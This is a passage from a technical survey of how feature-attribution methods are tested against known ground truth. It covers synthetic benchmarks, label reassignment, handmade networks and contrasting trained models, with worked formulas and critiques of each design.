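Each task comes in three versions, with white noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs as the background, for a total of twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. The authors trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on every dataset, and logistic regression on the linear ones. They compared sixteen attribution methods with four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge-detection filters, random noise and the image itself. One of their scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on pixels in the key.

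Smoothing the noise turns background pixels next to a tetromino into suppressors. Their noise resembles the noise underneath the shape, so a model can subtract one from the other. The models appear to do this, since logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy on the linear task with white noise and 100% with smoothed noise, although the shape had a lower weight in the smoothed images (0.02 against 0.03).

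Most attribution methods scored worse with smoothed noise, and the authors explain this by suppressors. If the networks do subtract neighbouring pixels, though, a faithful attribution has to credit those pixels, which the benchmark's ground truth marks as an error. Some of the drop in scores may come from real failures of the methods, but the benchmark cannot distinguish these from attributions that are correct about the model.

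With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and XOR tasks. This is a poor result for the methods if their purpose is to locate label-related pixels. It also shows that the score does not measure faithfulness to the network, since the filter does not use the network at all. The authors advise caution about the rigid task, where they had to make the shapes very visible before the networks could learn it.

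Redundancy also affects the key. In the linear task, the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L, so the key includes both locations in every image. A network could solve the task using only one of them. The paper acknowledges that a model may use only part of the key and that an attribution to that part is equally correct. Importance mass accuracy therefore gives full marks to an attribution confined to any part of the key. But this means an attribution entirely on the T's location gets full marks even if the network uses only the L's.

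The group has since developed methods that aim to identify relevance in the data more accurately. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend Pattern to local explanations of non-linear models and report gains on XAI-TRIS. These gains show closer agreement with a data key, but not necessarily with the model, as the redundant pair shows.

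### The blame problem

When an attribution disagrees with a data key, the attribution method may have misreported a model that uses the planted features, or the model may have learned something else and the method reported it correctly. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. He illustrates the second possibility with a synthetic dataset of Gaussian clusters. The key treats a feature as irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network's decision boundary nearest to that cluster depends on that feature. An attribution that correctly credited the feature would therefore score worse against the key.

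A passing score is doubtful for the same reason. If the network ignores a planted object and relies on something else, an attribution that highlights the object matches the ground truth but does not show what the network uses.

His preferred remedy is to take the key from a model simple enough to read. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a sum of terms w_i x_i plus a constant, and these terms can serve as the key for each input. A mismatch then counts against the attribution method. Suppressors appear in this key with their full weight because it describes the model, not the data. He acknowledges that a method that explains logistic regression accurately may still fail on a deep network. Using w_i x_i as the key also favours methods that use a zero baseline.

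Another approach is to compare networks that differ in how much they rely on a feature. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. The confounded training set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the balanced set had it on half of each, and a third set had no watermarks. They measured performance as the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. For the confounded networks, this probability fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had clearly used the watermark. For the balanced networks, it was about 0.89 on both.

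The attributions barely reflected this difference. Across five methods, the watermarked region received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whether the network had been trained on confounded or balanced data. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variance in the region's relative importance, while the type of training data explained only 2 to 3%.

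This evidence is harder to dismiss than a mismatch with a data key, because the accuracy figures show that the networks behave differently. It still does not prove that the attributions were unfaithful. A balanced network may need the watermarked pixels to cancel the watermark, as the sensor model needs x₂. The study used absolute values of the attributions, so positive and negative contributions that cancel would add up to a large total. The networks trained without watermarks gave the region the most importance, but the watermark disturbed them too, and their score fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones. Settling the matter would require measuring how much each network's output changed when the watermark was removed from an image, which the study did not do.

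One of its further experiments, which reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, points to a more specific cause. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the watermarked region less importance than the same region without a watermark. This is probably because such methods tend to compare pixels with zero, which had changed from black to white.

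### Which key answers which question

A test of faithfulness requires a model key, a record of the features the network relies on. A data key, which records the features planted in the data, can replace it only if the experimenter has shown that the network relies on those features and little else. High accuracy shows this only when the network could not be accurate using other features. For this reason, some later designs reassign the labels, and others, such as AttributionLab, build the network by hand.

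An engineer deciding which inputs to stop collecting also needs to know which ones the model relies on, including suppressors. Removing the second sensor because it is uncorrelated with the label would ruin an exact model. Someone who wants to know which change to an application would alter a bank's automated decision also needs to know what the model relies on. Whether that change would also make the applicant more likely to repay the loan is a causal question about the world, which neither key covers.

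Scientific discovery calls for attributions that measure relevance in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a study of gene expression in a blood cancer, where conditional Shapley values identified more of the true underlying variables than interventional ones. Because a pure suppressor received a score of 0.25, a researcher should still test directly whether any candidate gene is associated with the disease, both on its own and together with other genes.

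Looking for shortcuts or discrimination requires knowing both what is relevant in the data and what the model relies on. A watermark is a harmful shortcut if the network relies on it and its link with the label will not hold in use. An attribution can at best show that the network relies on the watermark. The link with the label has to be established from the data, and whether it will last depends on how the watermarks got into the data.

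## Datasets altered so that an accurate model must use a planted feature

Planted features can serve as ground truth for what a model uses if no network could be accurate without them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, build datasets that meet this condition by changing both the labels and the inputs. They make the original content a poor predictor of the label, add a mark that predicts it well, and conclude from high accuracy that the network uses the mark.

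They use X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre to explain why the dataset must be altered. The cancer centre has more cancer cases and prints a small timestamp on its images, so the timestamp predicts cancer. A network trained on these images may use the timestamp, or it may do equally well using only medical signs.

### Changing the labels

For a dataset with two classes, the procedure is as follows.

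1. Take ordinary data, such as photographs of two similar species of tern.
2. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
3. Choose a manipulation that alters only part of an image, such as adding a watermark, and apply it according to the new label, for example to every image that is now positive.
4. Train a network on the altered images and the new labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way, and continue only if it is clearly above p* = max(r, 1 − r).
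6. Compute attributions and measure how much of them falls where the manipulation can change the image.

The threshold p* is the best accuracy a network can expect without the watermark. Suppose it ignores the watermark and recognises the original species with accuracy a. It predicts the new label correctly if it is right about the species and the label stayed the same, or wrong about the species and the label flipped. Its expected accuracy is

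a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With r = 0.7, perfect recognition gives an accuracy of 0.7, and 90% recognition gives 0.66. With r = 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 for any value of a. The watermark always predicts the new label, so a network with an expected accuracy above p* must use it. With more than two classes, a table gives the probability of changing each class into each other class, and its largest entry replaces p*.

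On a finite test set, a network that ignores the watermark can still exceed p* by luck. Its chance of getting k or more of N images right is at most

Σ_{n=k}^{N} C(N, n) p*ⁿ (1 − p*)^{N−n}

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of N. With p* = 0.5, the chance of 18 or more correct answers out of 20 is (190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰, or about 0.0002. Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images per pair of species, so 95% accuracy means 190 correct answers. The chance of that is about 10⁻⁴⁴ at r = 0.5 and about 0.008 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 the threshold is 1, so no accuracy can prove anything.

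### What high accuracy leaves open

Accuracy above p* proves that the network relies at least partly on the watermark. At r = 0.7, the watermark accounts for at least 25 percentage points of a network's 95% accuracy, but the network may also use the bird. The accuracy therefore does not determine how an attribution should divide credit between the watermark and the bird.

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues set r = 0.5 in most of their image experiments. The bird then carries no information about the new label, so they expect nearly all of the attribution to fall on the region that the manipulation can change. They accept networks with slightly imperfect accuracy because they consider the remaining influence of other features small.

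They also state that features outside this region cannot contribute to high accuracy. This claim is too strong, because pixels that are unrelated to the label on their own may still help as suppressors. For example, one of their manipulations darkens the centre of a photograph. A dark centre may come from the manipulation or from a photograph that was already dark all over, and the brightness of the edges helps to tell which. A network that compares the centre with the edges uses both, so a faithful attribution would credit both. This problem should be smaller for a watermark, which a network can recognise by its shape.

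### Why the key includes places without a mark

Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can solve this task by using only the top edge and classifying an image as negative when no watermark is there. A faithful attribution for a negative image then highlights the empty top edge. A ground-truth mask that marks only the watermark at the bottom would count that attribution as an error.

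Zhou and colleagues define a manipulation's effective region as the features it changes. Their key is the joint effective region, the union of these regions over all the manipulations in the dataset. In the example, it contains both edges in every image. If only positive images have a watermark, the key for a negative image is the area where the watermark would have been. If the watermark's position varies within a rectangle, the key is the whole rectangle.

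The union makes the test less specific, because an attribution confined to the wrong part of the key, here the bottom edge, still gets a full score. The two shape locations in XAI-TRIS cause the same problem.

### The attribution percentage

The score for a heatmap is the share of the total attribution inside the region F, ignoring signs:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|

where s_i is the attribution score of feature i. This share has to be compared with the region's share of the image, because a uniform heatmap scores exactly that much. Suppose the region contains 40 of an image's 100 pixels. If every pixel gets a score of 1, the attribution percentage is 40%. If pixels inside the region get 3 and pixels outside get 1, it is 120/180, or 67%.

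A heatmap can have a low attribution percentage without misleading a reader. Suppose the region contains 5 of the 100 pixels, each with a score of 10, and the other 95 pixels each have a score of 0.5. The region stands out clearly, but the attribution percentage is only 51%, because the weak scores add up over a large area.

Some methods select features without scoring them. The attribution percentage does not work for these methods, because one that selected every feature would cover the whole key. Zhou and colleagues instead measure precision, the share of selected features that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key that the method selects.

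### Results on bird photographs

For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues looked for pairs of bird species that a network easily confuses and collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr. They used five manipulations: blurring the outer part of the photograph, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark with "IMG" and four random digits. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each on a random pair of similar species with a random manipulation. They set r = 0.5 and manipulated only the positive images.

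The researchers tested five attribution methods on the 70% of these networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy: the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, a gradient-based version of SHAP (a family of approximations to Shapley values), and GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a convolutional network's internal activations. None consistently put nearly all of its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Based on these averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it. That is clearly better than a uniform heatmap, but 31% of the attribution still fell on pixels that carry no information about the label by themselves.

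The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts "negative" by default unless it detects the watermark. They add that LIME and similar methods can easily hide an existing watermark but cannot easily create one. A heatmap may therefore be more misleading for a negative prediction than for a positive one, even when the same rule produces both predictions.

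The attribution percentage should also rise during training, since higher accuracy requires more use of the manipulation. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks, and the other combinations showed weak or noisy trends. In another experiment, the researchers varied how visible each manipulation was, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. Again only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, scoring higher on more visible marks, although in practice people most need help with marks they would otherwise overlook.

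Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using an attribution method on a real model, developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check that the method highlights it. Failure is a good reason to doubt the method for that kind of feature, but success is weaker evidence about other kinds, since SHAP's success with watermarks did not extend to the other four manipulations.

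### Attention and rationales in text

Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned positive and negative labels at random. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label.

They first tested attention weights, which some researchers treat as attributions. An attention layer gives each word a weight and uses the weights to average the words' vectors. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

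They then built two harder datasets. In both, the articles in one half of a review depended on the label, while those in the other half were randomly either all "a" or all "the". All networks exceeded 97% accuracy. The table shows averages over 11 training runs, and its last figure is calculated from the others.

| Articles that predict the label | Their share of words | Attention on them | Other articles' share of words | Attention on other articles |
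|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3% | none | none |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 12.6% |

When only the second half was informative, the uninformative articles received as much attention as the informative ones. The results also varied greatly between runs. In one run on the first-half dataset, nearly all the attention went to the informative articles, but this did not happen again when the researchers retrained the network.

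The architecture may explain part of this. Before the attention layer, a recurrent network processes the review in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it, and the model can get information about an article from another word's vector. The attention weights may then correctly show which vectors the model uses, but they do not show which words matter.

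Rationale models, which consist of a selector that picks words from the text and a classifier that receives only those words, did better. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions to select between 7% and 15% of the words in the dataset where all articles predict the label. Both came close to the best possible precision and recall, except that one version, at the lowest selection rate, tended to pick the first few words of a review, some of which were articles.

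On the two harder datasets, the rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but they included useless ones and left out useful ones. The problem was worse in the version trained by reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but not that each selected word affects it, so a reader could wrongly conclude that an article the classifier ignores influenced the prediction.

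### Where a removal operator returns

At r = 0.5, neither the key nor the score needs a removal operator. The key follows from how the researchers assigned the labels and from the network's accuracy on complete images, and computing the score only requires adding up attributions. The network also trained on images with and without the manipulation, so both are normal inputs for it.

The removal operator inside an attribution method can still affect its result. SHAP used the entire test set as reference images, and about half of those images had the manipulation. Comparing an unmarked image with marked ones may have helped SHAP attribute predictions to the absence of a watermark. A black baseline would not provide that comparison, so the 69% applies to SHAP with this choice of reference images.

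When r is above 0.5, the test itself needs a rule for missing features. Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1 in 120 further networks, all of which exceeded 95% accuracy. To derive how much attribution the region should receive, they treated the region and the rest of the image as two players and computed Shapley values of the network's accuracy. This requires the accuracy when only one of the two parts is available to the network. They assumed that the network cannot distinguish between images in which the available part is identical, which amounts to filling in the other part from the conditional distribution. They did not black out the other part because that would create out-of-distribution inputs.

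For a network with accuracy p, the region's share of the credit is then at least

(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect network, this is 1.5 − r, or 1 at r = 0.5, 0.8 at r = 0.7 and 0.5 at r = 1. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell clearly as r rose, as expected. The gradient followed the predicted range only for images with a watermark, and the other manipulations showed no such trend.

These results are weaker evidence than those at r = 0.5. At r = 1, the original image and the watermark are redundant, and the formula gives the watermark half the credit even if the network does not use it, as conditional Shapley values did for the two identical features. In that case, a faithful attribution would fall outside the range treated as correct.

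### Dogs on bamboo and birds in the sky

A model may not use a planted cue, even a strong one, if the original content is equally useful. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed photographs of birds on sky backgrounds and photographs of dogs on a bamboo forest background. A convolutional network trained on these images reached 97% accuracy on both the combined test images and the backgrounds alone. They concluded that the network had learned the background, so they used a ground-truth mask that assigns all relevance to the background and none to the animal.

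Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. The test on backgrounds shows that the background is enough to produce the network's answer, but not that the network ignores the animal when both are present. An attribution that assigns importance to the animal may therefore be correct. The shape of the mask is also a problem, because a dog-shaped hole in the background still reveals that there was a dog.

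Reassigning the labels would solve both problems. If the background determined the label and both animals appeared equally often on each background, neither the animal nor its outline would predict the label.

Adebayo and colleagues also made a second key by weighting the background mask by the method's own attribution for the background without an animal. They compared 15 methods with both keys using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Against the plain mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08. Against the second key, every method scored at least 0.78, and the same two variants scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. The second key partly measures whether a method gives similar heatmaps with and without the animal, and a method could do that without being faithful to the network.

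In the user study for *Debugging Tests*, 54 people judged whether models that classify dog breeds were ready for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With heatmaps from the gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. People may therefore fail to notice that a model relies on a planted feature even when the heatmap highlights it. *Debugging Tests* also assumes that the tester knows the spurious cue in advance, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that finding an unexpected cue is harder.

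### Labels from a known formula

An experimenter can also generate all the features and compute the labels from a formula, rather than alter existing data. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, describe an early version by Cortez and Embrechts, with 1,000 rows, four features and a weighted sum as the label. If the features vary independently, a model that predicts this sum exactly has to use every feature according to its weight. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, instead use synthetic data to compute reference Shapley values. These values require conditional averages, which can be computed efficiently when the dependence between features is known. They are useful for checking estimates, but as ground truth they depend on one definition of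 a missing feature.

A classifier is less constrained than a model that must predict an exact sum, and it may also rely on features that are correlated with those in the key. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, designed a generator to prevent this. In its standard setting, it creates ten clusters of points, and each point has 20 features. The features are independent within a cluster. Each has a one-in-four chance of influencing the cluster's labels, with a random weight between −1 and 1. The key for a cluster lists the features that influence its labels.

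Agarwal and colleagues claim that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the key. Their theorem covers only the most accurate model, and it assumes that the features are independent, the clusters are far apart and each cluster has a unique correct explanation. Their logistic regression has a test accuracy of 81.76% and their neural network 90.32%, which does not show that either is the most accurate model possible. Logistic regression cannot follow the key anyway, because it uses the same weights for all ten clusters.

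Even a perfect model may need features that the key leaves out. Suppose one cluster lies around x₁ = 6, x₂ = 0 and another around x₁ = 0, x₂ = 6. The label is positive when x₃ is positive in the first cluster and when x₃ is negative in the second. The key lists only x₃ for both, but the model needs x₁ or x₂ to determine which rule applies. The generator also places its clusters along different axes, so a feature can identify a cluster without being in its key. This placement violates the independence assumption, which the proof applies to the whole dataset, because a point with x₁ near 6 almost certainly has x₂ near 0. The key is still reasonable for small changes that keep a point within its cluster, but it fails for attribution methods that replace a feature with a distant baseline.

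The benchmark's published comparisons with a ground truth avoid these problems by using the coefficients of a logistic regression as the ground truth. This choice introduces a bias similar to that of a shared removal operator, because the model's gradient is proportional to its coefficients. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all had perfect feature agreement, which measures overlap between the top-ranked features. Gradient times input scored 0.205 and SHAP 0.195, not far above the 0.149 of random scores. Integrated gradients scored perfectly because the researchers switched off its multiplication by the input. With that step and a zero baseline, it would rank the features exactly as gradient times input does. Akhavan Rahnama's ground truth for the same kind of model, w_i x_i (each coefficient times its input), would favour gradient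 times input instead.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this key is the same for every input, although a local attribution should depend on the input. Their objection holds if the attribution measures the effect of a feature's actual value, but not if it measures the effect of a small change, because the coefficients rank those effects correctly for every input. They also point out that rank-based measures cannot distinguish a model with weights of (0.99, 0.01), where the second feature hardly matters, from one with weights of (0.99, 0.98), where it matters almost as much as the first.

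High model accuracy is the usual justification for the ground-truth attributions in image datasets labelled by a formula. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover developed datasets of this kind in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), where the label depends on visual features such as how often a pattern appears. For *Assessing Fidelity*, they placed simple shapes on textured backgrounds and trained a convolutional network to nearly perfect accuracy on each of three datasets. The first two use a single background for all images, and the third uses 5,640 textures.

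They scored thirteen attribution methods on the work needed to turn the heatmap into the key and on the overlap between the two. On the first dataset, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, came first on work and seventh on overlap, while GradCAM came sixth on work and second on overlap. The choice of score can therefore change the ranking even without any removal operator. Layer-wise relevance propagation came first or second on both scores in all three datasets, setting aside how ties are counted. Occlusion-based methods generally did poorly.

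RISE did much better on the third dataset, where the backgrounds varied. Its distance from the key, where 0 is perfect, was 0.30 on that dataset, compared with 0.91 and 0.82 on the first two. The researchers suspect that the third network had learned to ignore the background, which made masked images less disruptive. If so, the first two networks may still have responded to the background despite their near-perfect accuracy, which would make the key less reliable for them.

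*AttributionLab* (2023) reports a clear case of this problem, in which a network reached 100% training accuracy but used only the planted objects at the edge of the image and ignored those in the centre. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) advises caution with synthetic keys for the same reason, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still only assumes that its networks rely on the planted shapes. Label reassignment makes it possible to test this reliance by setting a threshold, the highest accuracy a network could reach without the planted feature. When the key has several parts, each part needs its own threshold, because accuracy above a single threshold for the whole key shows only that the network uses at least one part.

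## Models built or trained to rely on known features

Label reassignment makes a network use a planted feature by leaving no other feature that predicts the labels. Experimenters can also control the network more directly by writing its weights by hand, training several networks on different labels for the same images, or teaching a network a shortcut and checking that it uses it. The ground truth is then only as reliable as the evidence that the network uses the feature, and a check that deletes the feature requires a removal operator again.

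### A network that seemed to ignore an object

*AttributionLab* argues for handmade networks with the experiment mentioned above, in which a trained network used only the objects at the edge. The dataset contained just two images, one per class. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. The researchers then split each image into two single-object images. Accuracy was 100% on the edge objects and 50% on the central objects, so they concluded that the network completely ignored the centre.

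This conclusion goes further than the evidence. With two test images, a score of 50% shows only that the network assigned both central objects to the same class. Suppose a network computes e + 0.2c + 0.5 and chooses the second class when the result is positive. The values e and c represent the edge and central objects, and each is −1 for the first class, 1 for the second and 0 if the object is missing. The network classifies both full images correctly (−0.7 and 1.7) and both edge objects alone (−0.5 and 1.5). For the central objects alone it gets 0.3 and 0.7, so it assigns both to the second class and scores 50%. Yet the central object affects the output for both full images, so a faithful attribution should give it some credit.

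The check also deletes an object from each image, leaving only one, and the network was not trained on single-object images. The check is still good evidence that a network can reach perfect accuracy without recognising every planted feature, but it doesn't establish an exact ground truth.

### Weights written by hand

To obtain exact ground truth, the same researchers set the weights of a convolutional network by hand. The network finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. Each image contains several patches, each with its own colour, on a background of colour (20, 20, 20). The network detects a fixed list of colours, counts the pixels of each and converts the counts into class probabilities.

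The detector consists of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For whole numbers, the following combination is 1 if x exceeds i and 0 otherwise:

E_i(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

For x = 6 and i = 4, for example, it gives 2 − 1 = 1. A whole number equals N if it exceeds N − 1 but not N, so a match with N is

M_N(x) = ReLU( E_{N−1}(x) − E_N(x) )

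A pixel (r, g, b) has the target colour (R, G, B) if all three channels match:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU( M_R(r) + M_G(g) + M_B(b) − 2 )

Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Later layers add up the results. Every object pixel is therefore relevant, and pixels of the same colour are equally relevant. Pixels of the predicted colour raise its probability and those of other object colours lower it, so the ground truth also includes the sign of each object pixel's contribution.

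The researchers also built a version that behaves unpredictably when the input contains a colour that is neither a target nor the background. Such colours activate extra channels, which have random connections to the counting layers. This imitates how a trained network responds to out-of-distribution inputs.

They scored attributions by precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two. Precision here is the same as Zhou and colleagues' attribution percentage. A method fails if its F1 score is below 0.5.

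DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs of the contributions. It failed when they scored positive and negative contributions separately, because it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. LIME failed with one algorithm for segmenting the image into regions and passed with two others, only one of which also met a stricter threshold of 0.6.

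Integrated gradients and Occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the background colour, which the researchers call the true baseline. But this improvement is partly built into the test. With the background colour as baseline, both methods give a single background pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does, because the pixel already equals its replacement. The ground truth also defines relevance as the effect of adding a pixel to the background or removing it, so it shares a removal operator with both methods.

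Black should be as good a baseline as the background for the version that ignores unlisted colours, since that version counts neither. The failures with black therefore probably come from the version that reacts to unlisted colours. If so, they show that out-of-distribution inputs can harm an attribution method, but not that every network has one true baseline.

### Checking deletion tests against a handmade network

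Because the correct attributions for the handmade network are known, the researchers could also use it to check how well deletion tests work. They ranked attribution methods by F1 score for positive contributions and compared that ranking with the rankings from three tests that alter the input. One of these, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of N features and correlates the change in output with the sum of their attributions. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

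| Network's response to unlisted colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Out-of-distribution inputs made all three tests less accurate, and the insertion test's results no longer had any relation to the key. This is direct evidence of a problem that is usually hard to separate from poor attributions. However, the size of the loss depends on the random connections the researchers chose, so the tests may lose more or less accuracy on a trained network.

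Even without this effect, the insertion and deletion rankings were only moderately close to the key's. A deletion test can also go wrong on a model that handles every input as intended. Another of the handmade networks counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number. With eight white pixels and a divisor of five, the output is 3. Removing one white pixel lowers it to 2, but removing five leaves three and an output of 3 again. A test that removed white pixels in blocks of five would show no effect, even though every white pixel affects the output.

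### Unit tests for single behaviours

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small function. It pairs synthetic datasets with handmade networks that each have one simple behaviour, such as computing a weighted sum, applying a logical rule or letting one feature cancel another.

One unit contains features that do not affect the predicted probabilities. Suppose a network computes two class scores, 2x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, 2x₁ − x₂, so x₃ cancels out. An attribution for a probability should give x₃ zero, while an attribution for either class score should credit it.

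This part of the answer key hardly depends on the choice of removal operator, because no replacement value for x₃ can change the probabilities. The exception is conditional filling, which can give an unused feature credit for the information it carries about the other features.

Lee and colleagues used the unit to find a fault in Captum, a popular software library for attribution. DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a baseline output back through the network, had an average error of 62.9 on the probabilities. Captum was applying a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the class scores. When they corrected this, the error fell to zero. Handmade models are well suited to this kind of check because the correct answer is known.

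Other units need an answer key listing how much each feature contributes, and Lee and colleagues derive those amounts by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. In the interaction unit, a category of 0 or 1 determines the weight of a number. For example, if the weight is 1 for category 0 and 3 for category 1, an input with number 2 and category 1 produces an output of 6. Setting the number to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the category to zero lowers it by 4. Gradient times input assigns 6 to the number, while Shapley values with a zero baseline assign 4 to the number and 2 to the category.

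The published results imply that the key assigns full credit to the number and none to the category. Gradient times input had no error on this unit, and neither did integrated gradients, whose scores must add up to 6. The Shapley values therefore differ from the key mostly in how they divide the credit, and they correctly show that the category affects the output.

### From handmade to trained networks

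Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, so readers can check whether results on the handmade networks hold for trained ones. The table shows mean squared errors (lower is better) for the interaction unit and for the conflict unit, where some features cancel the effect of others.

| Method | Interaction, handmade | Interaction, trained | Conflict, handmade | Conflict, trained |
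|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The first three methods were perfect on the handmade interaction networks but not on the trained ones. On the conflict unit, they did much better on the trained networks than on the handmade ones, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were about as accurate there as sampled Shapley values. A method that passes or fails on a handmade network may therefore not do the same on a network trained for the same task.

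Attributions can differ between a handmade network and a trained one partly because the two networks can agree on all the data and differ elsewhere. The category is always 0 or 1, but integrated gradients follows a path through values such as 0.5, where the data do not constrain the network's output. For the conflict unit, Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' wiring. Their handmade network cancels a feature by pushing the gradients of its hidden units to zero, which leaves gradient-based methods with no signal to use. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. Sampled Shapley values change little between the two kinds of network because they depend only on the outputs for a limited set of inputs.

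The trained networks were also imperfect, particularly on the conflict unit, so some apparent attribution errors may accurately reflect what the networks had learned. Errors on the interaction unit varied widely between the five trials.

Kernel SHAP's larger error more likely comes mainly from using too few samples than from using a linear model to approximate a non-linear one, which is how Lee and colleagues explain its poor results. As Sarpong and Commey point out, kernel SHAP and exact Shapley values compute the same quantity, so with enough samples kernel SHAP should match the sampled Shapley values.

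*AttributionLab* presents its test as a way to refute general claims. If a method's developers say it works on any convolutional network, a single handmade network on which it fails proves them wrong, while passing the test proves very little. The argument is valid, but people who use attributions usually care about trained networks, and the colour counter is an unusual convolutional network that stops counting a pixel if one colour channel changes by a single level out of 255. The researchers found similar-looking heatmaps on a trained ImageNet classifier, but without ground truth for that classifier they could not check whether the heatmaps were wrong in the same way.

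### Different labels for the same images

Training two networks on different labels produces more realistic models but a less precise ground truth. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM dataset by pasting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It contains 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene. The ground truth is only that the objects matter more to the first network than to the second.

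Yang and Kim checked this by removing parts of the images. When they restored the original scene without the object, the object classifier's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene classifier's did not fall. When they replaced the scene with grey, only the scene classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

The falls to chance are weak evidence about the networks, because every object appears equally often in every scene. An image without its object therefore contains no information about which object was there, and no classifier could do better than chance. Accuracy on the complete images is better evidence of reliance. Both networks were over 90% accurate, which the balanced design makes impossible for the object classifier using the scene alone, or for the scene classifier using the object alone. The same reasoning applies in label reassignment with random labels. The removal checks do show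 that each network can do without the part it was not trained to classify.

The model contrast score is the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object classifier minus the average in the scene classifier. A method that gives those pixels an average of 0.6 in the object classifier and 0.2 in the scene classifier scores 0.4. An edge detector scores zero because it produces the same map for both networks. GradCAM scored highest among the heatmap methods, but TCAV, which scores whole concepts such as "dog" rather than individual pixels, did slightly better. Guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of how much the network relied on the dog.

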